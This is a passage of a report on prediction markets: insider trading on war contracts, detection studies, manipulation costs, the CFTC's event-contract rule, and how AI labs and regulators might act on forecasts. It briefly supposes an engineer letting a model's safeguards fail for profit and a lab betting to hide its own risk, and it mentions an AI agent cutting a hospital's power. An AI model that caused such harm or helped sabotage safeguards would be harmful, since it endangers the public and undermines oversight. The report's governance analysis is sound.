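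Nechepurenko mistakenly ties the $1.2 million to an Iranian strike on Israel in October 2024, citing Mitts and Ofir, who actually name the February 2026 strike. The analytics firm Bubblemaps also names the February strike and identified six suspected insiders with the same total, according to Fox Business' *Blockchain analysts say traders may have used insider information*.

Nobody has shown that the traders had secret information. ForkLog reports that the head of Bubblemaps, asked whether suspected insiders had links to the US government, said there was "no evidence that they are military or Americans at all". CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) describes a group of accounts that won 98% of their bets. That is hard to explain by luck alone, but among millions of accounts, some will have remarkable records by chance. If a million accounts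 each made five unrelated bets with a 10% chance of winning, about ten accounts would win all five.

A suspicious trade can still help an adversary even if it is usually a false alarm. Suppose strikes happen on one day in 200, and new accounts place large bets before half of the strikes but also on 2% of other days. After seeing such bets, the target should put the chance of a strike at

$$\frac{0.005\times0.5}{0.005\times0.5+0.995\times0.02}\approx 11\%.$$

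A country that expects an attack could use a forecast of an 11% chance to decide when to move its leaders or aircraft, even though a newspaper reader might ignore it.

### Can researchers identify the insiders?

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's trading in each market on its profit, its timing, how one-sided it was, and how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets and the account's own usual bets. The screen flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The bets in those pairs won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits.

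That is an average of about $680 per pair, so most of the flagged trades were far smaller than the Iran bets. The win rate is also less striking than it seems, because the screen selected partly for profit. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some patterns could be coincidence and that some bets could be hedges. But the screen also ignored positions below $500, so it could not catch insiders who kept their bets small.

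Nechepurenko reviews a second study, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who tested whether accounts' profits came from skill or luck. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times, randomly switching whether the account had bought or sold, and compared its real profit with the simulated ones. About 3% of accounts did significantly better than chance, and 44% of those that passed the test on one set of events also passed on another. But the test covers only accounts that traded on at least ten events, so it leaves out anyone who opens an account for a single bet.

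Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for those traders, based on when an account opened, how much it bet and whether it then became inactive. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders. In the Maduro case, one flagged account's profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar, but nobody knows how many of the other accounts belong to insiders.

A third approach looks at prices instead of accounts. It measures how much of a price's total move came before the news:

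$$\text{leakage score}=\frac{\text{price just before the news}-\text{opening price}}{\text{final value}-\text{opening price}}.$$

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure how much of a contract's total price move came before the news. If a contract opens at 10 cents, trades at 28 cents just before the news and pays $1, the score is 20%, because 18 cents of the 90-cent rise came early. The method produced a score for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. It worked on one of 32 contracts from documented insider cases. In 14 of the 32, words such as "strike" or "custody" were too vague to fix the moment of the event.

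Fan and colleagues tested events up to three days away, and their results suggest that knowing who is buying gives no more early warning than the price alone. New and large accounts did buy slightly more before events, but not enough to improve the predictions noticeably.

They also warn that profits from good timing don't prove inside knowledge. The most consistent winners made 62% of their trades by posting offers for others to accept, compared with 36% for other accounts. That looks more like professional trading than people rushing to trade on a secret.

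These results don't rule out leaks. Fan and colleagues read prices and purchases once a day, at midnight UTC, so they could easily miss a bet made an hour before a strike. A few leaks would also barely affect an average over 338 ladders.

### Profiting from public office

An insider's trade can be unethical even if it reveals nothing. An official who buys a contract a minute before an announcement gives no useful warning to an enemy but still takes money from whoever sold it. Officials who can profit from secrets may also be slower to make them public.

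POGO cites a finding by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective that long-shot bets on military contracts succeeded unusually often. This is suspicious because cheap bets on politics usually lose a lot of money. The finding doesn't show which winners held office, and some may simply have followed the military news closely.

US law covers this kind of trading poorly. Mitts and Ofir explain that insider-trading law mainly applies to securities such as shares, and most event contracts probably aren't securities. Wire fraud requires the stolen information to have commercial value to its owner, which the date of a military raid may not have. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has an anti-fraud rule, but when they wrote, it had never used the rule against a prediction-market trader in a contested case. They want the agency to confirm that the rule covers soldiers, officials and employees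 who break a duty of confidentiality.

### Moving a price to mislead people

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed prices up by 5 percentage points in one group, pushed them down by 5 points in another and left the third alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups, and they tracked how quickly other traders closed it.

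The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 points after 60 days. Each bet cost at most 200 units of play money, worth $2 as a charitable donation at the time. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and in those where Metaculus had published a forecast on the same question. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

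These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, so the results probably don't apply to a contract on which people have bet $100 million. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast the results with those of a 1998 racetrack experiment, where the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But public questions about AI disasters are often just as small. For example, Manifold's market on an AI loss-of-control incident had 26 traders.

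Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader whose estimate was 10 points too high. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. They describe such distortions as temporary, but find that these can last longer when other traders copy the market price. When the price settles, their model gives

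$$\text{price error}=\text{share of the money}\times\text{error in the rich trader's estimate}.$$

With 40% of the money, the price would be off by 4 points. That hardly matters for an election priced at 50 cents, but much smaller sums could distort the price of a rare event. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance, and a manipulator with a tenth of the money trades as if the chance were 50%. Under the formula, the price would be 6.8 cents, more than three times the correct 2 cents.

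It also matters whether the manipulator wants to raise an alarm or suppress one. The table uses Hanson's automated market maker with the $1 million subsidy Sempere proposed, and assumes no one else trades.

| Manipulation | Money needed | Result if the disaster happens | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price from 5% to 20% | $57,000 | $463,000 profit | $57,000 loss |
| Lower the price from 20% to 5% | $463,000 | $463,000 loss | $57,000 profit |

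A government could easily afford to raise a false alarm by pushing a market's price up. Pushing the price down to hide a real danger takes more money, but the manipulator usually gets it back with a profit. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 20%, someone who pushes the price down to 5% will make money four times out of five and look like a good forecaster. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back up, but only if they knew about the danger.

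News coverage of market odds makes manipulating them more worthwhile. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* warns that when news organizations treat these odds as authoritative, foreign adversaries gain a new way to influence the public. A false price can then mislead the public before traders correct it.

### Causing the event to win the bet

There seems to be no public case of anyone starting a war, an attack or an epidemic to win a bet. Few people could do it, and those who could usually have far more at stake than a payout on Polymarket.

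Changing the date of an event is much easier. An officer who delayed the strike on Iran from February 28 to March 1 would have changed which contracts paid, without changing whether the strike happened. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because commanders delay operations for many legitimate reasons. The lack of known cases is therefore reassuring about bets that start wars, but it is only weak evidence that bets don't influence their timing.

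Larger subsidies would increase the temptation to cause a disaster, because a saboteur can win as much from an automated market maker as its sponsor can lose. In the $1 million market, someone planning to cause the disaster could spend $214,000 to push the price from 5% to 50%, then make a profit of $769,000 when it happened. The Policy Analysis Market limited bets to a few tens of dollars, which was too little to motivate terrorism but also too little to encourage much research. Identity checks would deter some saboteurs without reducing the rewards for research, though they would also deter some honest insiders.

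### Is the warning worth the leak?

Traders who illegally use inside information may be the ones who make a market's price informative. In *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, the law professor I. Nelson Rose (2026) calls insider betting "ethically repulsive" but also one of the advantages prediction markets have over other forecasting methods. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called trades by informed insiders "sort of an inevitability" with "a lot of benefits", according to Quartz.

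The public seems to gain little from leaks about secret military operations. The February 28 contract was at only 17% when Magamyman started buying, and 71 minutes is too short for most people to prepare. Mitts and Ofir also describe an account that made about $485,000 by betting $38,500 on Maduro's capture, placing its largest trades hours before the public announcement. If the account held its shares until they paid out, it bought them at an average of 7 or 8 cents. Stricter enforcement against soldiers and officials would therefore probably deprive the public of little warning.

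Hayek's argument for markets doesn't depend on stolen secrets, because a shipping clerk or a translator can lawfully trade on what they notice at work. Banning insiders might even help them, since traders may stop making offers if they fear that the other side knows the date of a strike. The dilemma is harder when an organization is hiding a danger that the public has a right to know about.

### Trading by staff at AI companies

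OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, but did not reveal which trades the employee had made. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales had found 60 accounts with a total of 77 suspicious positions on events involving OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in 2023.

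US prosecutors have also charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with using inside information about what people were searching for to make more than $1 million on Polymarket (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

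The known bets suggest that technology workers trade on what they know. But those bets are about products, executives and search rankings, so they don't show that such trades would reveal a dangerous AI model. Trades that did reveal one could benefit the public. If OpenAI staff had bet on an incident like the Medicare breach, which the Australian government learned of three months late, a rising price might have prompted questions sooner.

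But a rising price wouldn't have shown Australia which system to secure, whereas a direct report would have. The bet would also give the employee a reason to keep the problem quiet until they had finished buying. Worse, a person who maintains a model's safeguards could profit from letting them fail. A contract on an AI incident may be easier to abuse this way than a contract on war, because one engineer might be able to cause the incident and make it look like a mistake. The company could also push the price down by betting against an incident at its own lab, making the risk look small.

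### The US rule of December 4, 2026

The CFTC has a new rule for deciding whether an event contract is contrary to the public interest. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule covers terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and any activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The agency can add similar activities later. The rule applies if a contract's payout depends on whether such an event happens, its extent or something that happens during it. It presumably wouldn't cover a contract on oil prices, even though a war would move them.

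The rule doesn't ban these contracts automatically. The CFTC will weigh any value a contract has for hedging losses or producing useful prices against the risks of unreliable settlement, manipulation and misuse of confidential information, and against the burden on exchanges' compliance systems. But it expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail this review "in the overwhelming majority of cases".

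A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and then follows a fixed schedule.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 15 | The exchange receives the CFTC's concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may respond and propose changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The CFTC's market oversight director may recommend a decision |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| Day 90 | The commission may issue a final order |

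An exchange can request or agree to an extension. If the commission issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which means February 2027 at the earliest.

The list includes neither AI nor natural disasters, so contracts on earthquakes, natural pandemics and accidents caused by AI appear to fall outside the rule unless the CFTC adds them. The rule would cover a contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and might cover one on the theft of a model's weights, since theft is a crime. Contracts on broader AI incidents are harder to classify. If an AI agent cut off a hospital's power, for example, investigators might need months to decide whether anyone had broken the law.

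### Offshore exchanges and bills in Congress

The rule will do little about trading outside the United States. Lawfare's analysis of the Van Dyke case says the CFTC can block these contracts only on exchanges registered with it, and that power controls what the exchanges list, not who trades or what traders know. Van Dyke used Polymarket's offshore exchange, which the power doesn't cover. If registered exchanges drop war contracts, more of that trading may move offshore, where Mitts and Ofir say informed traders already face fewer legal constraints.

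Members of Congress have proposed going further. The DEATH BETS Act, from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin, would ban contracts related to war, according to ForkLog. Representative Ritchie Torres' H.R. 7004 would leave the contracts in place but bar federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on important nonpublic information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that this bill would have deterred the trading they studied. Those trades appear to have involved soldiers, foreigners and company insiders, most of whom the bill doesn't cover.

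Schiff also wants Congress to overturn the December rule and accuses the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, of "blind devotion to industry interests". Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* notes that the measure would have to survive a presidential veto. The Block reports that the CFTC proposed a separate rule in the same week to protect bettors from fraud and dishonest markets. The December rule applies only to contracts, so scored panels and AI forecasters can keep publishing probabilities of war and terrorism.

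## How can labs and regulators act on a forecast?

A forecast doesn't have to be high to justify action. The hypothetical $10 billion rule was worth adopting at any chance of disaster above 2%. In general, a precaution that costs *C* and prevents a fraction *e* of a loss *L* is worth taking when the chance of the loss, *p*, satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{eL}.$$

For example, an AI lab might be able to halve the damage from a possible $1 billion accident by delaying a release, at a cost of $2 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 0.4%.

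Under this rule, a warning that is right one time in four justifies a precaution that would save at least four times its cost if the event happened. The lab's delay qualifies because it would save $500 million, or 250 times its cost. But if the lab had to withdraw a product at a cost of $200 million to prevent the same damage, the chance of the event would have to be above 40%, so a one-in-four warning would not be enough.

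In Fan and colleagues' data, a geopolitical event followed within a week about 26% of the time after a warning from the deadline ladder and about 2% of the time otherwise. These warnings should therefore change a decision only if the precaution becomes worthwhile at a probability between those two figures. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the weekly risk exceeds 1%, a shipping company should take it every week, even without a warning. If it is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 40%, these warnings are not enough to justify it.

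The forecast also needs some room for error. A 4% forecast would justify the lab's delay even if it were nearly ten times too high, but a 0.5% forecast leaves much less room, and prices of a few cents can be wrong by more than that.

The lab and the public may also have different break-even points. If the lab would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay is worthwhile for society when the forecast probability is above 0.4%, but for the lab only when it is above 4%. Between those thresholds, a lab could follow the rule correctly and still take a risk that a regulator should forbid.

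### Triggers

A trigger is an action that someone commits in advance to take when a forecast crosses a set level. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere imagines a donor who promises $100 million for the response to an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage. The donor could release the money after the attack, or earlier, when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Aid agencies can use weather forecasts in the same way to prepare for floods. Donors who doubt that the attack will happen can still make the promise, because they don't expect to pay.

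The probability at which a donor should release money depends on the damage an attack would cause. If $100 million would halve a $1 billion loss, releasing it makes sense only when the probability of an attack is above 20%. At 5%, the donor should spend at most $25 million to halve the same loss. But an attack that causes "over $1 billion" in damage could cause much more. If the average loss from such an attack were $4 billion and $100 million would still halve it, the donor could release the full amount at 5%.

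Triggers also give people a reason to manipulate the forecast. A security company that expected a large share of the $100 million might spend the $214,000 needed to push one of Sempere's subsidized markets from 5% to 50%. A lab that had to delay its product whenever the price passed a set level would want to push the price down and would usually profit from doing so.

A donor could make manipulation harder by requiring the price to stay high for two weeks and a separate panel to agree. This would also slow the response, which might not matter for stockpiling equipment but could be disastrous if an attack were days away. Forecasts without money at stake can be targets too. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Adam Siegel, whose company builds forecasting platforms for governments, thinks Russia is trying to corrupt a Swedish platform that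 serves Ukraine.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can turn out to be wrong because people acted on it. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes a contract on whether Google would hire a senior executive on time. The company had missed that goal for six quarters, and employees betting on its internal market gave the hire a very low chance of happening on time. Google's leaders then "made some hard decisions" and met the deadline. The forecast scored badly but may have been one of the market's most useful.

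Triggers tied to a market price have a serious problem because traders can anticipate the response. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a cyberattack happens, and a donor will release funding for prevention if the price reaches 10 cents. The attack has a 20% chance if nobody acts and a 4% chance if the donor does. If the price is above 10 cents, traders expect the donor to act, so the contract is worth only 4 cents. But at 4 cents the donor won't act, so the contract is worth 20 cents.

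The price can settle only at the trigger itself, with traders unsure whether the donor will act. If they think the chance of a release is 62.5%, the contract is worth

$$0.375\times20+0.625\times4=10\text{ cents}.$$

The price is then a poor measure of the danger. If the chances were twice as high, at 40% without the money and 8% with it, the price would still settle at 10 cents.

The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, in this case of an attack *if the donor does not release the money*. In the example, this contract should trade at 20 cents, which would give the donor reason to release it. But the donor would then nearly always release the money when the danger was high, and the exchange would have to refund the bets. Traders would have little reason to research a contract that was unlikely to pay out.

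### Conditions that are not causes

Conditional forecasts can also make a good precaution look harmful. This can happen when a lab delays some releases after seeing private test results, even if a delay always halves the risk of an accident.

| Private test results | Share of models | How often the lab delays | Accident risk without a delay | Accident risk with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
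| Reassuring | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

Traders who know these figures but can't see a model's results would correctly price an accident at 3.5% if the lab delays and about 1.5% if it doesn't. The first price is higher because two-thirds of the delayed models had worrying results, compared with about one in twenty of the others. A regulator who attributed the difference to the delay itself would mistakenly conclude that delays more than double the risk.

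The lab could fix this by publishing the test results before trading starts. Traders could then compare models with similar results, and would find that a delay halves the risk. The lab could also decide a few close cases by coin flip, so that among those cases the delayed models would be no more dangerous to begin with, on average, than the others. A coin flip is reasonable for a short delay but hard to defend when thousands of lives may depend on the decision.

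AI forecasters might separate cause from correlation by comparing many combinations of circumstances. Alexander reports that at least one company is already trying this, but that no studies show how well it works.

### Forecasts tied to a laboratory trial

A regulator might use conditional forecasts to estimate how much a set of safeguards would reduce a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports expert forecasts for a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In that scenario, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers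 and orders.

At AIRO's rate of $220 billion in damage for 100,000 deaths, reducing the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points is worth about $1.9 billion a year, so the safeguards would be worthwhile in this scenario if they cost less than that. But nobody can check whether the experts judged the safeguards' effect correctly.

A randomized trial can check part of the reasoning behind a forecast. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with predictions by 77 superforecasters and specialists.

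| | Median prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Completed all three with language models too | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected the models to help much more than they did. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the institute's earlier study, most participants had underestimated AI's performance on a written virology test. They expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. A trigger based on the written test would have been met much earlier than one based on practical laboratory skill.

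Active Site's trial tested models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. Forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. A regulator could commit now to requiring DNA screening if a new trial found such a gap. This trigger would be hard to manipulate by betting, and random assignment would show the models' effect on success rates. The regulator would still need judgment to estimate the risk of an epidemic from laboratory skill.

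### Why internal markets stayed small

Google has run two internal prediction markets that attracted many traders, but few managers used the forecasts. About a fifth of employees traded on the first, Prophit, in the three years after its launch in 2005. Schwarz started the second, Gleangen, in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022.

Managers often needed other things from a forecast more than accuracy. When Schwarz offered to improve the forecasts behind Google's data-center purchases, most managers accepted that a prediction market would be more accurate, but their incentives favored forecasts that other teams could understand, adjust and connect to their own systems. At Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent company as Google, a vice president agreed that a market would spread safety information between divisions, but objected because the division wanted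 to restrict that information.

Google's market also had the wrong questions about AI. Before ChatGPT came out, employees forecast when Google would add language models to its own products. Schwarz thinks executives would have been more interested in what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do, and that forecasts about competitors are easier to use because they don't threaten anyone's project. Anthropic announced its own internal market for decision-makers in 2024. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) lists further problems with company markets, including few traders, weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives.

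The US intelligence agencies' market had similar trouble. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it in ten years. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56% a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% people not knowing that the forecasts were accurate. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use or unclear methods.

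No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, which thought that running a finished system was outside its research mission. Funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues consider the market more accurate than traditional reports, but *Too soon to tell* (2019) disputes the comparison because traders chose to take part and could update their forecasts, while analysts writing reports often face a deadline and may get no chance to revise. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that an internal market needs analysts from different desks to trade on the same question, which conflicts with rules that limit who can see each secret. US intelligence standards also require analysts to state their confidence in the evidence, which a market price can't convey.

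Britain's government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, has also ended, and RAND closed its public forecasting platform in 2026 after two years. Ukrainian officials write the questions for Sweden's platform, Glimt, so unlike many other platforms, it has users who want the answers. Siegel reports that some of those answers go into Ukraine's intelligence analysis.

### Safety frameworks and the EU code

AI labs' safety frameworks usually define levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, a company that signs must estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The estimate can be a date range or a probability distribution, and can draw on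 surveys, combined forecasts and work with other developers.

The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but it may answer with a word such as "moderate". A regulator can't use such a word in the cost-loss rule or easily score it later. The code is stricter about safety margins, which must account for possible errors and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A lab whose forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress should therefore prepare earlier than their forecasts suggest.

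The code already contains a kind of trigger. A company may not proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable, and must act before proceeding if they are likely to become unacceptable soon. The code does not define "soon" or "likely" numerically, so each company has considerable freedom to interpret them. The risk levels depend mainly on what a model can do, which makes forecasts more useful for deciding when to build protections than for deciding whether to release a model. For example, if a protection takes nine months to build, the lab needs to know the probability of reaching the next risk level within nine months.

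A taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed combining their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date, though the companies could all make the same mistake. There is also no agreement on where to set thresholds. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that companies and regulators should justify their thresholds, but did not agree on how. They could use the cost-loss rule to do this if they can estimate the loss.

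### Governments and insurers

Governments already use computer forecasts of conflict, mostly to follow violence that has begun. According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use a model called ViEWS, and UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use a rival called CAST. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, finds three public models useful where fighting is under way but considers all models unreliable for predicting new conflicts.

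RAND finished a more general AI forecasting system in February 2026. At The Economist's request, the system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. It had no classified information, and nobody checked its work as they would for a government client. Buyers should ask for forecasts that have been scored against outcomes before relying on such a system. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covers a dispute over one supplier's claims that it can predict world events.

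Publishing a forecast can also cause harm. Scognamillo warns that a prediction of unrest may tempt a government to crack down early. The UN's migration agency forecast in April that conflict, drought and floods would displace 304,362 people in Somalia within three months, but it withheld some of the geographic detail.

Insurance could give labs a financial reason to respond to forecasts. Sempere suggests that a major insurer might sell catastrophe cover at 5 cents per dollar. A lab would pay $50 million for $1 billion of cover, and would save $20 million if the insurer cut the price to 3 cents because of a new safeguard. The premium would have to cover the insurer's costs and profit, so a price of 5 cents would normally imply a chance of catastrophe below 5%. Insurers would need enough money to pay many customers at once, since one AI failure could affect them all.

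### Binding triggers, advice or neither

The most ambitious supporters of markets want forecasts to automatically trigger funding or precautions. Their best argument is that organizations ignore advice. Asterisk points out that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions.

Supporters of panels and AI forecasters generally prefer to advise decision-makers. For example, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought professional forecasters and specialists together to compare policies for reducing the risk from misaligned AI. Part of the benefit may come from taking part, which a lab would miss if it only read an AI forecaster's number. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarization, and that scenario exercises get experts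 and decision-makers to think together.

Skeptics would not use these forecasts to make decisions about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, such as better defenses against cyberattacks. The Lowy Institute essay compares prediction markets to fortune tellers because their forecasts come without explanations.

A binding trigger is easiest to defend when a false alarm does little harm, such as when it only requires extra tests or more staff to monitor a model. A mistaken or manipulated forecast could do great damage if it halted a model's development for a year. For decisions this serious, a lab could instead commit to responding publicly to the forecast, without committing to a particular action. This would make the forecast harder to ignore, and manipulating it would be less profitable than under a binding trigger.

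### A practical protocol

A lab or regulator could put this into practice in six steps.

1. Start with a decision and work back to questions that forecasters can answer. RAND gives the example of how to position NATO forces in Poland. That depends on whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, which in turn depends on how quickly Russia can rebuild its armored forces. A lab deciding whether to delay a model might ask for the chance that it will break into an outside organization's systems within 90 days of release.

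2. Choose the questions whose answers are most likely to change the decision. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, rated questions by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction by AI. An event that would change it greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions resolving by 2030, those based on expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters rated them, and the process was slow, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing just one or two questions per interview in future.

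3. Write down the cost, the expected benefit and the break-even probability before seeing any forecasts. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the result can simply move the threshold.

4. Get forecasts from a scored panel and from an AI forecaster that has not seen the market price, and compare them with the base rate. Add a market price if the law allows the contract and enough people trade it. If all the forecasts are on the same side of the threshold, the differences between them don't affect the decision. If they aren't, first check whether they use the same definition and deadline, then ask what evidence each forecaster has that the others lack. While this goes on, take the precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse.

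5. Name one person who has the authority to delay the release and must respond within a fixed time, perhaps five working days. That person should either act or explain in writing why not, and the regulator should get a copy. Nobody involved in the decision should be allowed to bet on the outcome.

6. Publish the question, the forecasts, the threshold and the response, but leave out details that would help an attacker or endanger people. After the deadline, publish the scores together with a list of the precautions taken. A forecaster who warned of an accident that the lab then prevented will get a poor score, and readers should be able to see why.
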